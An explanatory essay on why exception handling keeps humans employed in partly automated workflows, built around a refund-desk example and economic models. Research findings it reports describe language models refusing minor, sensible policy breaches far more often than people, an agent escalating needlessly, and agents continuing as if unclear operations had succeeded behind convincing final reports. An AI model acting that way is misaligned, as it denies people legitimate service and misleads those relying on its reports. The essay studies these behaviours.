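# Why exception handling keeps humans employed in partially automated workflows

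## What exceptions are and how they reach a person

Exception handling is the work people do on cases that an automated system cannot finish, is not allowed to decide or gets wrong. It appears wherever software takes over only part of a line of work. A shop's chatbot answers questions about delivery dates but passes a billing dispute to a clerk, and a driverless truck that meets a police roadblock sends a remote employee a request for advice. Call centres, trucking firms, hospitals and translation agencies have automated some of their work and still employ many people. One explanation is that someone has to handle the exceptions.

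A workflow is the sequence of steps that completes a piece of work, such as issuing a refund or reading a scan. In partial automation, software completes some of the steps or some of the cases, and people do the rest. An exception is a case that a person must deal with because the system cannot complete it, has no permission to decide it, or completes it wrongly. A case that the system completes by itself is ordinary, whether or not anyone looks at it afterwards.

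### A refund request, step by step

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Twenty clerks used to handle 50 each, and the shop has now assigned an AI agent to the queue. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "agent" only for software in which a language model runs the workflow and acts on other systems through tools, such as by looking up an order or issuing a payment. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by this definition.

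At intake, software records each request, finds the order and sorts the request, which may send it straight to a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a queue sorted this way in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China. Software there separated standardised customer issues, which an AI agent could take, from all other chats, which went to human workers. The standardised group made up 5.8% of chats. That share reflects how much Alibaba chose to entrust to an early system, so it doesn't show how much a current one could handle.

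The agent then tries to handle the request by reading the customer's message, looking up the purchase and comparing both with the shop's policy, such as a full refund for unworn goods within 30 days. Before any refund is paid, the request has to pass a permission check and a confidence check.

The permission test is a rule the shop sets, such as "a person decides any refund above $200". OpenAI, which sells the technology, recommends human oversight for sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, but only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. A limit set by law would not lapse so easily.

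*Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) formally sets out the confidence test as a comparison of costs. Suppose a clerk's time on a case costs *c*, a wrong decision costs *w*, and the agent's chance of being right is *p*. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, while handing the case over costs *c*, so the agent should act only when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*w*. If a clerk's time on a refund request costs $5, the threshold is 75% when a wrong refund costs $20 and 95% when it costs $100. The number of exceptions is therefore partly a business decision, because the same agent facing the same requests should hand over more of them when errors cost more or clerks' time costs less.

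Language models do not apply this rule well by default. DiSorbo and Ju gave eight of them decisions such as whether to approve a loan, together with a stated accuracy, and measured the accuracy at which each model went from mostly handing over to mostly acting. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. Without the stated accuracy, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. A small model trained on worked examples of the cost comparison chose correctly almost every time, even in a field absent from its training. Its score fell to about 84% when the accuracy was not stated, so comparing costs is easier to teach than estimating *p*.

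A request that passes both tests ends in a payment or a refusal, and a correct refusal completes the case just as a payment does. A request that fails either test goes to a clerk, and this handover from the system to a person is called an escalation. At Taobao, the agent completed 35.0% of 11,069 chats alone. Monitoring software escalated 44.1% because the problem exceeded the agent's abilities and 8.6% because the customer showed frustration or doubt. In the remaining 12.3%, the supervising worker stepped in unprompted.

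Handing a chat from software to a person can make it longer and lower the customer's rating. Wang and colleagues matched escalated chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start. Chats that the software escalated for technical reasons lasted 19.1% longer, with no measurable loss of quality. Chats that it escalated because of frustration lasted 40.8% longer, and customers rated them almost a full point lower on a five-point scale, partly because the worker joined only after the conversation had gone badly.

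Some escalations are unnecessary. In a test conversation from *XYEval* (2026), a simulated customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent finds the rule against such refunds and refuses. When the customer insists on a supervisor, the agent transfers the call, although nothing about the case required a person.

The clerk then decides, and the system records the decision. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to log who approved what and when, so an auditor can follow it later. It also warns against sending every action to a reviewer, because people who must approve everything soon approve without looking.

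### Four kinds of remaining work

Remaining work is all the human work left after automation. Observers often treat it as one lump, but in the refund department it has at least four parts. On a typical day:

- The agent cannot solve 90 requests. One customer has sent back a single shoe; another wants a refund on a gift from someone whose name she does not know.
- It may not decide another 60, because they are above the $200 limit.
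- It finishes the other 850, and a clerk checks 100 of those.
- Clerks also do things that nobody ever gave to the agent, such as arguing with the courier about lost parcels and training new colleagues.

The 90 unsolved requests and the 60 expensive ones are exceptions, since a person has to settle them. The 100 checks are not exceptions, because a refund that the agent paid correctly is still an ordinary case even if a clerk spent two minutes checking it. If the checks and later complaints turn up ten wrong refunds among the 850, those ten are also exceptions, discovered late, and the day's total is 160 exceptions and 840 ordinary cases. The checks, the courier, the training and the agent's upkeep are remaining work as well.

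The split matters because each part shrinks for different reasons. A better model reduces the unsolved requests, while raising the limit to $500 immediately removes most of the expensive ones without any technical progress. Neither change affects the courier. If the clerks spend most of their day on checks and couriers, exceptions explain little of why they still have jobs.

Errors that surface late are the easiest to miss because the agent's own report may look fine. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *AGIBenchmark* that a refund can go through twice even when the agent's final message is convincing. They tested 15 models with freely downloadable weights on invented office and household tasks. In some runs, the first attempt at an operation, such as a booking, returned an unclear status. When the operation had gone through, the agents completed 67 of 180 runs, about the same as the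 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When it had not gone through, they completed 14. This is what one would expect if most agents carried on as though the operation had worked. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply came up, the agent neither successfully checked nor successfully tried again. Several of these models were weak (three completed none of the 24 basic tasks), so the rates do not carry over to the best systems, though the type of error might.

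A workflow exception can be confused with a programming exception or a system failure. Programmers call any event that interrupts a running program an exception. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types for language-model agents, including a misclicked button and an outdated memory, and software can repair many of these without involving a person. A workflow exception can also occur without a system failure. UC Today's trade explainer *Your Automation Works Perfectly. Until Something Slightly Unexpected Happens* (2026) points out that the tool may be running normally while a strange invoice or a missing approval still needs someone's judgement.

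### From fixed rules to language models

Before language models, the usual way to automate office work of this kind was robotic process automation. A specialist writes a fixed set of rules, and a bot follows them by clicking and typing in other programs as an employee would. The bot can handle only the cases its rules cover. It fails if a software update moves a button or renames a field on a form, changes a person would hardly notice.

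For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at two organisations that had tried to automate workflows. A hospital spent about 18 months on a bot for insurance paperwork that saved roughly a fifth of one employee's time. Updates to the patient-record system and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. A large company automated one invoice workflow with a bot that was 60% accurate at launch and took six months to reach 95%. Five people working with the bot could then do what had taken 20. Because a single wrong invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, the company assigned two people to watch the bot continuously. Despite the savings, the company chose not to automate other workflows this way.

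A language-model agent does not need a rule for every situation. It can read a badly worded complaint or find a button that has moved. Fixed rules still have the advantage for repetitive work, though. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a rule-based bot and an agent to fetch breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal and ran each twice, a week apart. The bot was right 98.9% of the time against 96.5% for the agent, and it was about 13 times faster and six times cheaper per report. The agent ran on a small, cheap model, and the portal stayed stable, so the bot never met the kind of change that usually breaks it. Firms can also combine the two approaches. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established automation platforms now let customers insert an agent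 as one step in a rule-based workflow, for example to draft a reply or route a message to the right employee.

Agents change the sort of exception that reaches people. A bot tends to get stuck when a form it uses changes, and somebody notices, whereas an agent is more likely to produce an answer, which may be wrong. Much then depends on reliability, meaning how consistently a system gets a case right across repeated tries and small variations. The software company Sierra measures reliability with simulated customers, sometimes requiring an agent to pass the same task four times out of four. On Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a test in which agents must search 698 bank documents while serving a customer, the best model in May 2026 passed 37.4% of tasks on one try and 20.6% on all four.

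Such scores go out of date quickly. The best single-try score had been 25.5% in March, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since put the leading model at 51.3%. An older test shows how far scores can rise. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), agents talked simulated customers through repairs to their phone service, and the strongest model named in the paper scored 49%. Sierra reported that by 2026 leading models routinely passed 80% on that kind of task.

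### The long tail

The requests that defeat the agent have little in common with one another, which is much of the difficulty. Sorted by kind, the shop's day might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of request | Requests a day | What would have suited it before AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unworn item, back within 30 days | 520 | The shop's own order system |
| Parcel never arrived, courier confirms | 180 | The shop's own order system |
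| Wrong size or colour sent | 100 | The shop's own order system |
| Order cancelled before dispatch | 60 | A rule-based bot |
| Partly paid with a gift card | 30 | A rule-based bot |
| Customer charged twice | 20 | A rule-based bot |
| 60 other kinds, one or two a day each | 90 | A clerk |

The last row is the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the work. Here it contains 60 of the 66 kinds and 9% of requests. Before the agent came, the shop's clerks handled every kind by hand. The right-hand column shows what would have suited each kind, following a diagram in *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst et al., 2018). The diagram divides work by frequency into a part that suits traditional automation, a part that repeats too seldom for that but might suit bots, and the rarest work, which only people can do.

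That last label partly reflected cost. The invoice company in the study by Wornow and colleagues paid $250,000 to a vendor and consultants for a single workflow, and no shop would spend that much to settle one request a day. This argument is much weaker for an agent that doesn't need separate rules for each kind of case. Another obstacle remains because the knowledge needed for rare cases is often known only to particular employees. UC Today gives the example of a finance employee who knows which supplier always sends faulty invoices.

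Rare cases and exceptions overlap but are not the same. Most of the 60 requests above the limit involve unworn coats, as common a case as any the shop handles, and they go to a clerk only because of the price. An agent may also settle a rare gift-card problem that it has never handled before. The hours spent on rare cases have to be calculated separately, because a rare case usually takes longer than a common one.

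### Task, job and headcount

A job such as refund clerk is a bundle of tasks, such as checking receipts, and headcount is the number of people who hold that job. Automation takes over tasks, and its effect on headcount depends on whether new tasks appear and how demand responds. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who call it displacement when machines take over people's tasks, and reinstatement when new technology creates tasks for people, such as watching the bot. Displacement need not shrink a job's headcount if demand is elastic, that is, if it grows more than in proportion when a service becomes cheaper or faster. Suppose the agent halves the human time per refund, so that 1,000 requests a day need ten clerks instead of 20. Cheaper refunds might persuade the shop to accept returns for a year rather than a month. If requests then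 rise to 2,000 a day, it needs 20 clerks again, and at 2,500 it needs 25. If they stay at 1,000, ten clerks have no refunds to handle, however many exceptions the other ten are dealing with. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job"; Gans replies that there may be less work and fewer people doing it.

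There are four competing views of what happens to people's jobs in partly automated workflows. The first is that exceptions keep people employed, because software always leaves cases that somebody has to settle. The second is that the remaining work runs out, because each improvement turns some exceptions into ordinary cases. The third is that people stay mainly because of law, demand and duties outside the automated workflow, and exceptions play a minor part. The fourth is that people do stay, but on worse terms, with lower pay or a working day made up of the cases the machine could not handle.

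## The view that exceptions keep people in work

On the first view, the refund clerks keep their jobs because the agent will always hand over some requests that need a person. Those requests may not be enough to keep all the clerks employed, since 90 hard refunds a day could occupy 20 clerks or two. Researchers in psychology and economics have offered at least four arguments for why the remaining cases would keep these clerks in work. Each rests on its own assumptions, so if one is wrong, the others could still hold.

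### The tasks designers leave behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer handles normal operation and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate", which may be an odd mix that nobody chose to suit a person.

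Operators have to watch the machine and sometimes take over from it. Even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs an alarm, and somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Nor can an operator check a computer's decisions as they happen if the plant bought the computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators have to do it just when the plant is behaving strangely and they need more skill than usual.

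Something similar could happen in the refund department. A clerk who sees only disputes has to reconstruct each case from the chat log, and a new clerk who has never processed a plain refund may not recognise what is odd about an unusual one. Bainbridge worried that plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) likewise worries that people may not gain judgement if AI software does the routine work that used to teach it.

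How badly skills fade is still in dispute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, whose hospitals had introduced AI assistance. When they worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found a growth that can turn cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and some other measures did not fall significantly. The aviation evidence is firmer. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their hand-flying skills but get worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge was partly wrong, because she expected manual control to suffer too, but losing diagnostic skill matters more for someone who handles exceptions.

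Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the most spending on training. Staff costs then do not fall in proportion to exceptions. She suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, which would be like deliberately giving clerks some ordinary refunds to process. In an economic model in *Workflows and Automation*, workers similarly keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks it cannot do. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of such tasks therefore barely changes output. This protects workers only temporarily, because automating the rest of the cluster makes it efficient to adopt the automation fully.

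The main objection is that Bainbridge explains why the remaining work is hard but says little about how many people do it. A plant with two operators fits her argument as well as a plant with 200. She also notes that a system can shut itself down, without an operator, where stopping is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft cannot do that in flight, but a shop's system can settle a doubtful $20 claim by paying it. Her premise has also weakened, because designers can now hand a task to a language model without first working out how to do it.

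Bainbridge's defenders can reply that a small number of cases may still take many hours of work. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining ones cost more than average. Bainbridge also argues that people will always be involved because automating some operations costs more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human in them. Agents have weakened the first reason by lowering the cost of automation. The second may well last, but it concerns public acceptance, so it fits better with the third view, in which law and demand keep people employed.

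### Passing the hard cases up

In an economic model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, firms exist partly to protect the time of people who know a lot. Less knowledgeable employees take every problem first and pass up only those they can't solve, which is known as management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey research that uses the model to explain wage inequality, firm growth and offshoring. They report that the early evidence supports many of the model's main implications, although they both helped to develop the model.

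Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, added AI to this model. Their setup has few parts:

- Each person has a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1.
- Each piece of work brings a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person solves it if *z* exceeds the difficulty, so someone with *z* = 0.5 solves half of all problems.
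- A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver. Every question uses up a fraction *h* of the solver's working time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

A worker gets stuck on a share 1 − *z* of problems, and each question takes a solver *h* days, so one solver can support *n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers. If *h* = 0.5 and *z* = 0.5, then *n* = 4. The four workers start four problems and get stuck on two, and answering those two questions fills the solver's day. If the solver can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 3.6 on average. The same five people working separately would solve 2.9.

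In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI is computing power that firms can rent and turn into any number of agents, all with the same knowledge. Each agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, whether taking on problems or answering questions. Ide and Talamàs call the AI basic if its knowledge matches that of people who were workers before it arrived, and advanced if it matches that of people who were solvers.

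They illustrate the two cases with *h* = 0.5, people's knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an AI with knowledge of 0.425 (basic) or 0.85 (advanced). Solving their equations for those values gives the following, where an income of 1 equals the value of one solved problem:

| | Before AI | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking on problems, with a solver to ask | 76.4% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
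| People working alone | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| People solving what others cannot | 23.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| Income of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Income of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Basic AI nearly doubles the share of people who handle exceptions. The agents are cheap and get stuck on 57.5% of problems, so firms want many more solvers. Someone with knowledge of 0.6, for example, moves up from routine work to solving. This is the most favourable case for the view, but even here the gains are uneven. The best solvers move to supporting AI agents, while the least knowledgeable workers compete with those agents and get help from weaker colleagues.

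Advanced AI has the opposite effect. An agent that solves 85% of problems seldom needs help, so one solver can look after about 13 such agents instead of three or four. The AI also answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, which used to be a solver's job. A person with knowledge of 0.8, who solved other people's exceptions before AI, goes back to ordinary cases. Ide and Talamàs note that the same AI could count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, because solvers tend to know more in economies with a better-trained population or better communications.

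Nobody in the table loses a job. This result depends on Ide and Talamàs's assumption that there is always more worthwhile work than people and machines can do together, so a displaced solver always finds routine work. In an online appendix, they drop this assumption and let computing power exceed what the available work needs. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, which would be 85% of people in the advanced case above. The most knowledgeable people still work on problems the AI cannot solve.

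The model also ranks all problems on one scale of difficulty, so no one who knows less than the AI could solve a problem that it can't. Real systems are more uneven. Margondai and colleagues call the frontier of AI ability "jagged" because systems that beat experts at some tasks fail at others that people find easy. This supports the view that exceptions keep people in work, since an agent could outperform the clerks on average and still leave them cases that an ordinary clerk can settle, like the returned single shoe. That support may not last, because the same review describes the remaining human advantages as shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

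The model also simplifies by assuming that everyone in it knows when they are stuck. DiSorbo and Ju's experiments showed that language models often misjudge how likely they are to be right, so people must also find errors that no agent reported. The model therefore understates the human time that agents need, at least until agents get better at judging their own accuracy.

A law could also restrict AI to giving advice. In the model, this benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, because the AI helps them without competing for their cases. The most knowledgeable workers earn less than they would alongside autonomous agents, and total output is lower. Such a law would therefore help people who do routine work more than specialists who handle exceptions.

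### Steps that multiply

Michael Kremer's O-ring theory takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory*, models production as a series of tasks, all of which have to go well. If *q* stands for the quality of each task, output is

*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

so a single task of quality zero ruins everything. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

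Suppose a clerk has ten minutes to establish the facts of a disputed refund and then decide it. Five minutes on each step gives an 80% chance of getting that step right, so 64% of disputes end correctly. Now suppose software establishes the facts, also with 80% accuracy, and the clerk spends all ten minutes on the decision and gets it right 95% of the time. Then 76% of disputes end correctly (0.8 × 0.95), although the software is no better at its step than the clerk was. If the software improves to 90%, each further gain in the clerk's judgement adds more correct outcomes, because fewer good decisions rest on wrong facts. This is how partial automation can raise workers' earnings, and why Gans and Goldfarb think that scores of a job's exposure to AI exaggerate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

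By the same arithmetic, the protection can end abruptly. If software does both steps at 80%, it settles 64% of disputes correctly, and the clerk adds 12 points. At 90%, it settles 81% correctly alone and 85.5% with the clerk, who now adds 4.5 points. If a correct outcome is worth $100 to the shop and ten minutes of the clerk's time costs $5, the clerk's contribution falls from $12 per dispute to $4.50, which is less than the clerk costs. The shop would then drop the clerk, even though the clerk still decides better than the software. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that smooth improvements in machines can lead firms to automate in jumps, sometimes several tasks at once.

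One objection is that their result concerns pay, not whether people stay employed. The result assumes that people spend the freed time doing better work on the same number of cases. A shop might instead keep decisions at five minutes and have each clerk handle twice as many disputes. If a correct outcome is worth $20, an extra five minutes on a dispute costs $2.50 and brings in $2.40, so the shop would keep decisions short and need half as many clerks unless the number of disputes grew. The extra care is easier to justify where mistakes are expensive, as with the invoices that Wornow and colleagues described.

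The multiplication also applies to the steps within one case, but not across cases. A badly handled gift-card dispute does not spoil the 850 refunds that the agent finished that day, though it may harm the shop's reputation. Gans and Goldfarb therefore give a good reason to keep a person on an unautomated step that every case must pass through. Their reasoning is weaker for a separate pile of odd cases, which a firm could refuse, settle with a payment or send elsewhere.

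Firms can also change who does what. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that the outcome depends on how costly it is to split a task from the rest of the job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that firms may still give AI a step that people do better if AI does the steps around it.

Defenders of the O-ring argument can answer that some step will always resist automation, and their argument depends on that being true. In Autor's slides, the value of an hour of labour grows as fast as output as long as the tasks that only people can do keep a fixed share in production. Once computers can do every task, an hour of labour is worth only the computing power it saves, which stays the same however much the economy grows. There would still be plenty of work to do, but it would matter little whether people did it.

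### Skills that wear out in the machine

The three arguments above treat the AI's ability as given, at least for a while. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that it decays. An agent that handles refunds well today will handle them worse next year if nobody maintains it, because the world it learned from will have changed. The paper distinguishes three sources of decay. A software update can break the shop's tests of the agent. Customers may start asking for new things, or fraudsters may find a new trick. The shop may also change its own rules, making previously correct answers wrong.

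Maintenance here means evaluating the AI's answers, auditing them, handling exceptions and writing new guidance. The AI's capability, *k*, changes from one year to the next as follows:

*k* next year = (1 − *δ*) × *k* + *η* × *L*

Here *δ* is the share of capability that decays in a year, *L* is the number of people doing maintenance, and *η* is how much capability each of them adds. Economy-wide productivity rises with *k*, though less than in proportion. People move between maintenance and all other work until both pay the same. In the long run, the share of the workforce in maintenance settles at

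*s* = *γδ* / (*γδ* + (1 − *α*)(*r* + *δ*))

where *γ* measures how strongly capability raises productivity, *α* is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, and *r* is the rate at which people discount the future. With *γ* = 0.05, *δ* = 0.15, *α* = 0.35 and *r* = 0.04, the share is 5.7%. It stays above zero for any positive rate of decay, which is what the title means. There is no last mile after which the human work is over.

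Ansari and colleagues drew the four values at random 200,000 times from ranges they considered cautious, such as 8% to 25% for annual decay. The average share was 5.85%, and 95% of the results fell between 2.6% and 9.3%. They did not measure the decay rate, but they suggest ways to do so, such as tracking how often a shop's tests of its agent stop working after a software release. They also mention "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, so some of them may have a commercial interest in this kind of work.

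Faster decay has a limited effect on the share. With the other values unchanged, the share is 1.5% at a decay rate of 1% a year and only 6.9% at 100%, when the AI would forget everything annually. The share depends more on *γ*, and raising *γ* from 0.05 to 0.08 increases the share from 5.7% to 8.9%. Studying a single job could not establish the value of *γ*, because it describes the whole economy.

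The most important assumption is in the first equation, where only people add capability. If nobody does maintenance, *k* and output both shrink towards zero, so a positive share of human work is almost built in. But software can already do some of this work, such as grading answers or generating test cases. If the equation included a term for maintenance by software, then with the values above, the human share would fall to zero once software did as much maintenance as about 6% of the workforce could have done. Ansari and colleagues defend their result by noting that many users can share one improved procedure, which makes maintenance more worthwhile. That is a good argument for doing the maintenance, but it doesn't show that people have to do it.

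*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a rival model with the opposite end point. In this model, accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks, and capital flows disproportionately to tasks with little data, which in the refund shop would be the rare cases. Production eventually becomes entirely capital-driven, even when tasks depend on one another in a way that would normally make the remaining human ones more valuable. The disagreement is over whether rare cases appear faster than machines can learn them, which neither model can settle alone.

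The calculated share is also weaker evidence about jobs than it seems. Ansari and colleagues fix the total amount of labour and assume that everyone works, so the 94% of people outside maintenance have jobs by assumption. The remaining 6% includes people who do evaluation and auditing as well as those who handle exceptions, and they might work for the AI's supplier or for a contractor in another country. A refund clerk could lose her job even if the economy-wide share of maintenance work stayed at the model's 6%.

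## The view that the remaining work shrinks until the job goes

On the second view, the number of requests the refund agent cannot solve, now 90 a day, will keep falling. The next version of the agent learns from the clerks' decisions, the shop raises its $200 limit as the results improve, and eventually too little work is left to make up a job. The best-known proponent of this view is Dario Amodei, whose company sells models that would do this learning.

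### Amodei on the last tenth of a job

Amodei made the argument at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, with programmers as his example. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Programmers would become more productive as long as there were small pieces that only they could do, but "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that in May he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

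Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, compares AI with farm machinery. Early machines did parts of the farmer's work, so farmers produced and earned more. Even when machines did 90% of the job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Then tractors and combine harvesters took over nearly everything, and farming went from employing most of the labour force to employing only 1% or 2% of it. Farm workers found jobs in factories. Amodei doubts that displaced workers will be able to move to other jobs in the same way this time, because AI is improving faster than farm machinery did and would also be good at many of the new jobs.

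Amodei made his May 2026 remark about everyone doing the last 10% of a job on stage beside the banker Jamie Dimon, and added that this 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He invoked Jevons' paradox, the observation that people burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, read this as a new story, in which jobs multiply instead of disappearing. But the January essay already contained the idea, as the middle stage of the farming history. In a Bloomberg interview recorded five days before the event, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei described the same tenfold gain and added, "But eventually it gets close to 100%." He already saw signs at Anthropic that AI was no longer making some software engineers more productive and that it would be better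 to let the AI do the work.

He now states the forecast less firmly. He presents the figure of half of entry-level jobs as a rough indication of "how crazy things could be", and he is "truly uncertain" about what people will find to do in the long run. But he has not withdrawn the claim that the last tenth shrinks. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) makes a similar point about displacement and adds that the company cannot say how much displacement there will be.

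If people do 10% of the work on each case, demand has to grow tenfold to keep all of them busy, and if they do 1%, it has to grow a hundredfold. An agent that goes from doing 90% of the work to 99% therefore removes nine-tenths of what people were still doing at the same volume. Amodei says that companies can choose to do more with the same staff, but that this "requires creativity". A refund department has little room to do more, since few shops want refunds to grow that much.

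### Exceptions as teaching material

A clerk who settles an exception leaves a record of the case and the decision. If she refunds half the price of the single returned shoe and notes her reason, the shop can add a rule about incomplete returns to the agent's instructions, and the rule takes effect the next day. The shop can also save the case with similar ones and use them to train the model.

AI companies do the second on a larger scale. Amodei describes how they measure what each new model does badly, collect tasks that show the weakness and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed the fault was inherent in the technology. He says developers fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within a few months, though he gives no count. If he is right, the clerks who handle exceptions now are producing the material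 that lets the agent handle later ones.

### Teaching models when to bend a rule

A language model can attempt a rare case that no rule covers, but it may decide badly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested whether models decide sensibly when following a policy to the letter would be foolish.

The researchers wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it, and varied the size of the breach in six steps. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, and the shop's price varies from $10.01 to $25 across versions. They gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and recorded how often each refused to break the policy.

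People considered the size of the breach. At $10.01, 92.3% of them would buy the flour. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, while 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused regardless of the size. In the scenario closest to the refund shop, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, and the policy accepts only shirts in their original condition. Most people (72.7%) would take the shirt back, but the models usually would not. Even Google's models, the most flexible, refused significantly more often than people in 48 of the 60 combinations of scenario and breach.

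An agent that turns away the torn shirt leaves a clerk to reverse the decision if the customer complains.

DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to make the models more sensible. Asking them to reason from an ethical theory barely helped. GPT-4o, told to weigh consequences, declined the flour at $10.01 because spending the extra cent might upset the friend. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Training on people's own answers worked much better, as the same gap shows for two other models:

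| Version of the model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on people's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on people's written explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned from only 50 explanations per scenario. Its training covered four or five of the ten scenarios, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The last row matters most for the long tail because training on one scenario improved decisions in the others. A shop may therefore not need examples of every kind of rare request. DiSorbo and colleagues also checked whether the trained models had become lenient about everything and concluded that they had not.

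Because the experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, it is stronger evidence that developers can teach this sort of judgement than that today's models lack it. Its results also may not fully carry over to a real refund desk. The participants were laypeople answering single questions with no money of their own at stake, and a professional might keep closer to the policy. Nobody argued back, as customers do. Even the best-trained versions differed from people by about 16 points, which would still leave some of these requests for the clerks.

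### Handing over a run of steps

According to Demirer and colleagues, people can lose a step they do better than the AI because checking its output takes effort. Someone who uses AI for a single step has to request the output and check it. When the AI does several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, each output goes straight into the next step and the person checks only the end result.

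Suppose a clerk deals with a claim for damaged goods in three steps. She collects the evidence, judges whether the courier caused the damage and writes the decision. The numbers are invented:

- By hand, the steps take her 6, 2 and 6 minutes.
- Each attempt by the AI costs her 2 minutes for instructions and checking, and she repeats it until the result is right.
- The AI succeeds in 90% of attempts at collecting evidence, 80% at judging the damage and 90% at writing the decision.

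If the judgement were the only step, the clerk should do it herself, because it takes her 2 minutes by hand and the AI would need 1.25 attempts on average, or 2.5 minutes of her time. But if she keeps it, the AI's two steps take about 2.2 minutes of her time each, and the whole claim takes 6.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), and the claim takes her 3.1 minutes. She judges damage better than the AI does, but to use her skill she has to stop the AI, check what it has collected and start it again. With these numbers, she would save time by handing over the judgement even if the AI got it right only 40% of the time.

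The saving depends on the final check taking no longer than a check of one step. If the clerk needed more than about four minutes to go back through the evidence and check the decision, she would do better to keep the judgement. The example also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The AI may fail every time on a very odd claim, and the clerk will then have to take over. Chaining therefore threatens the odd cases less than it threatens steps that people do well in every case, which are the steps that Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring argument relies on to protect workers.

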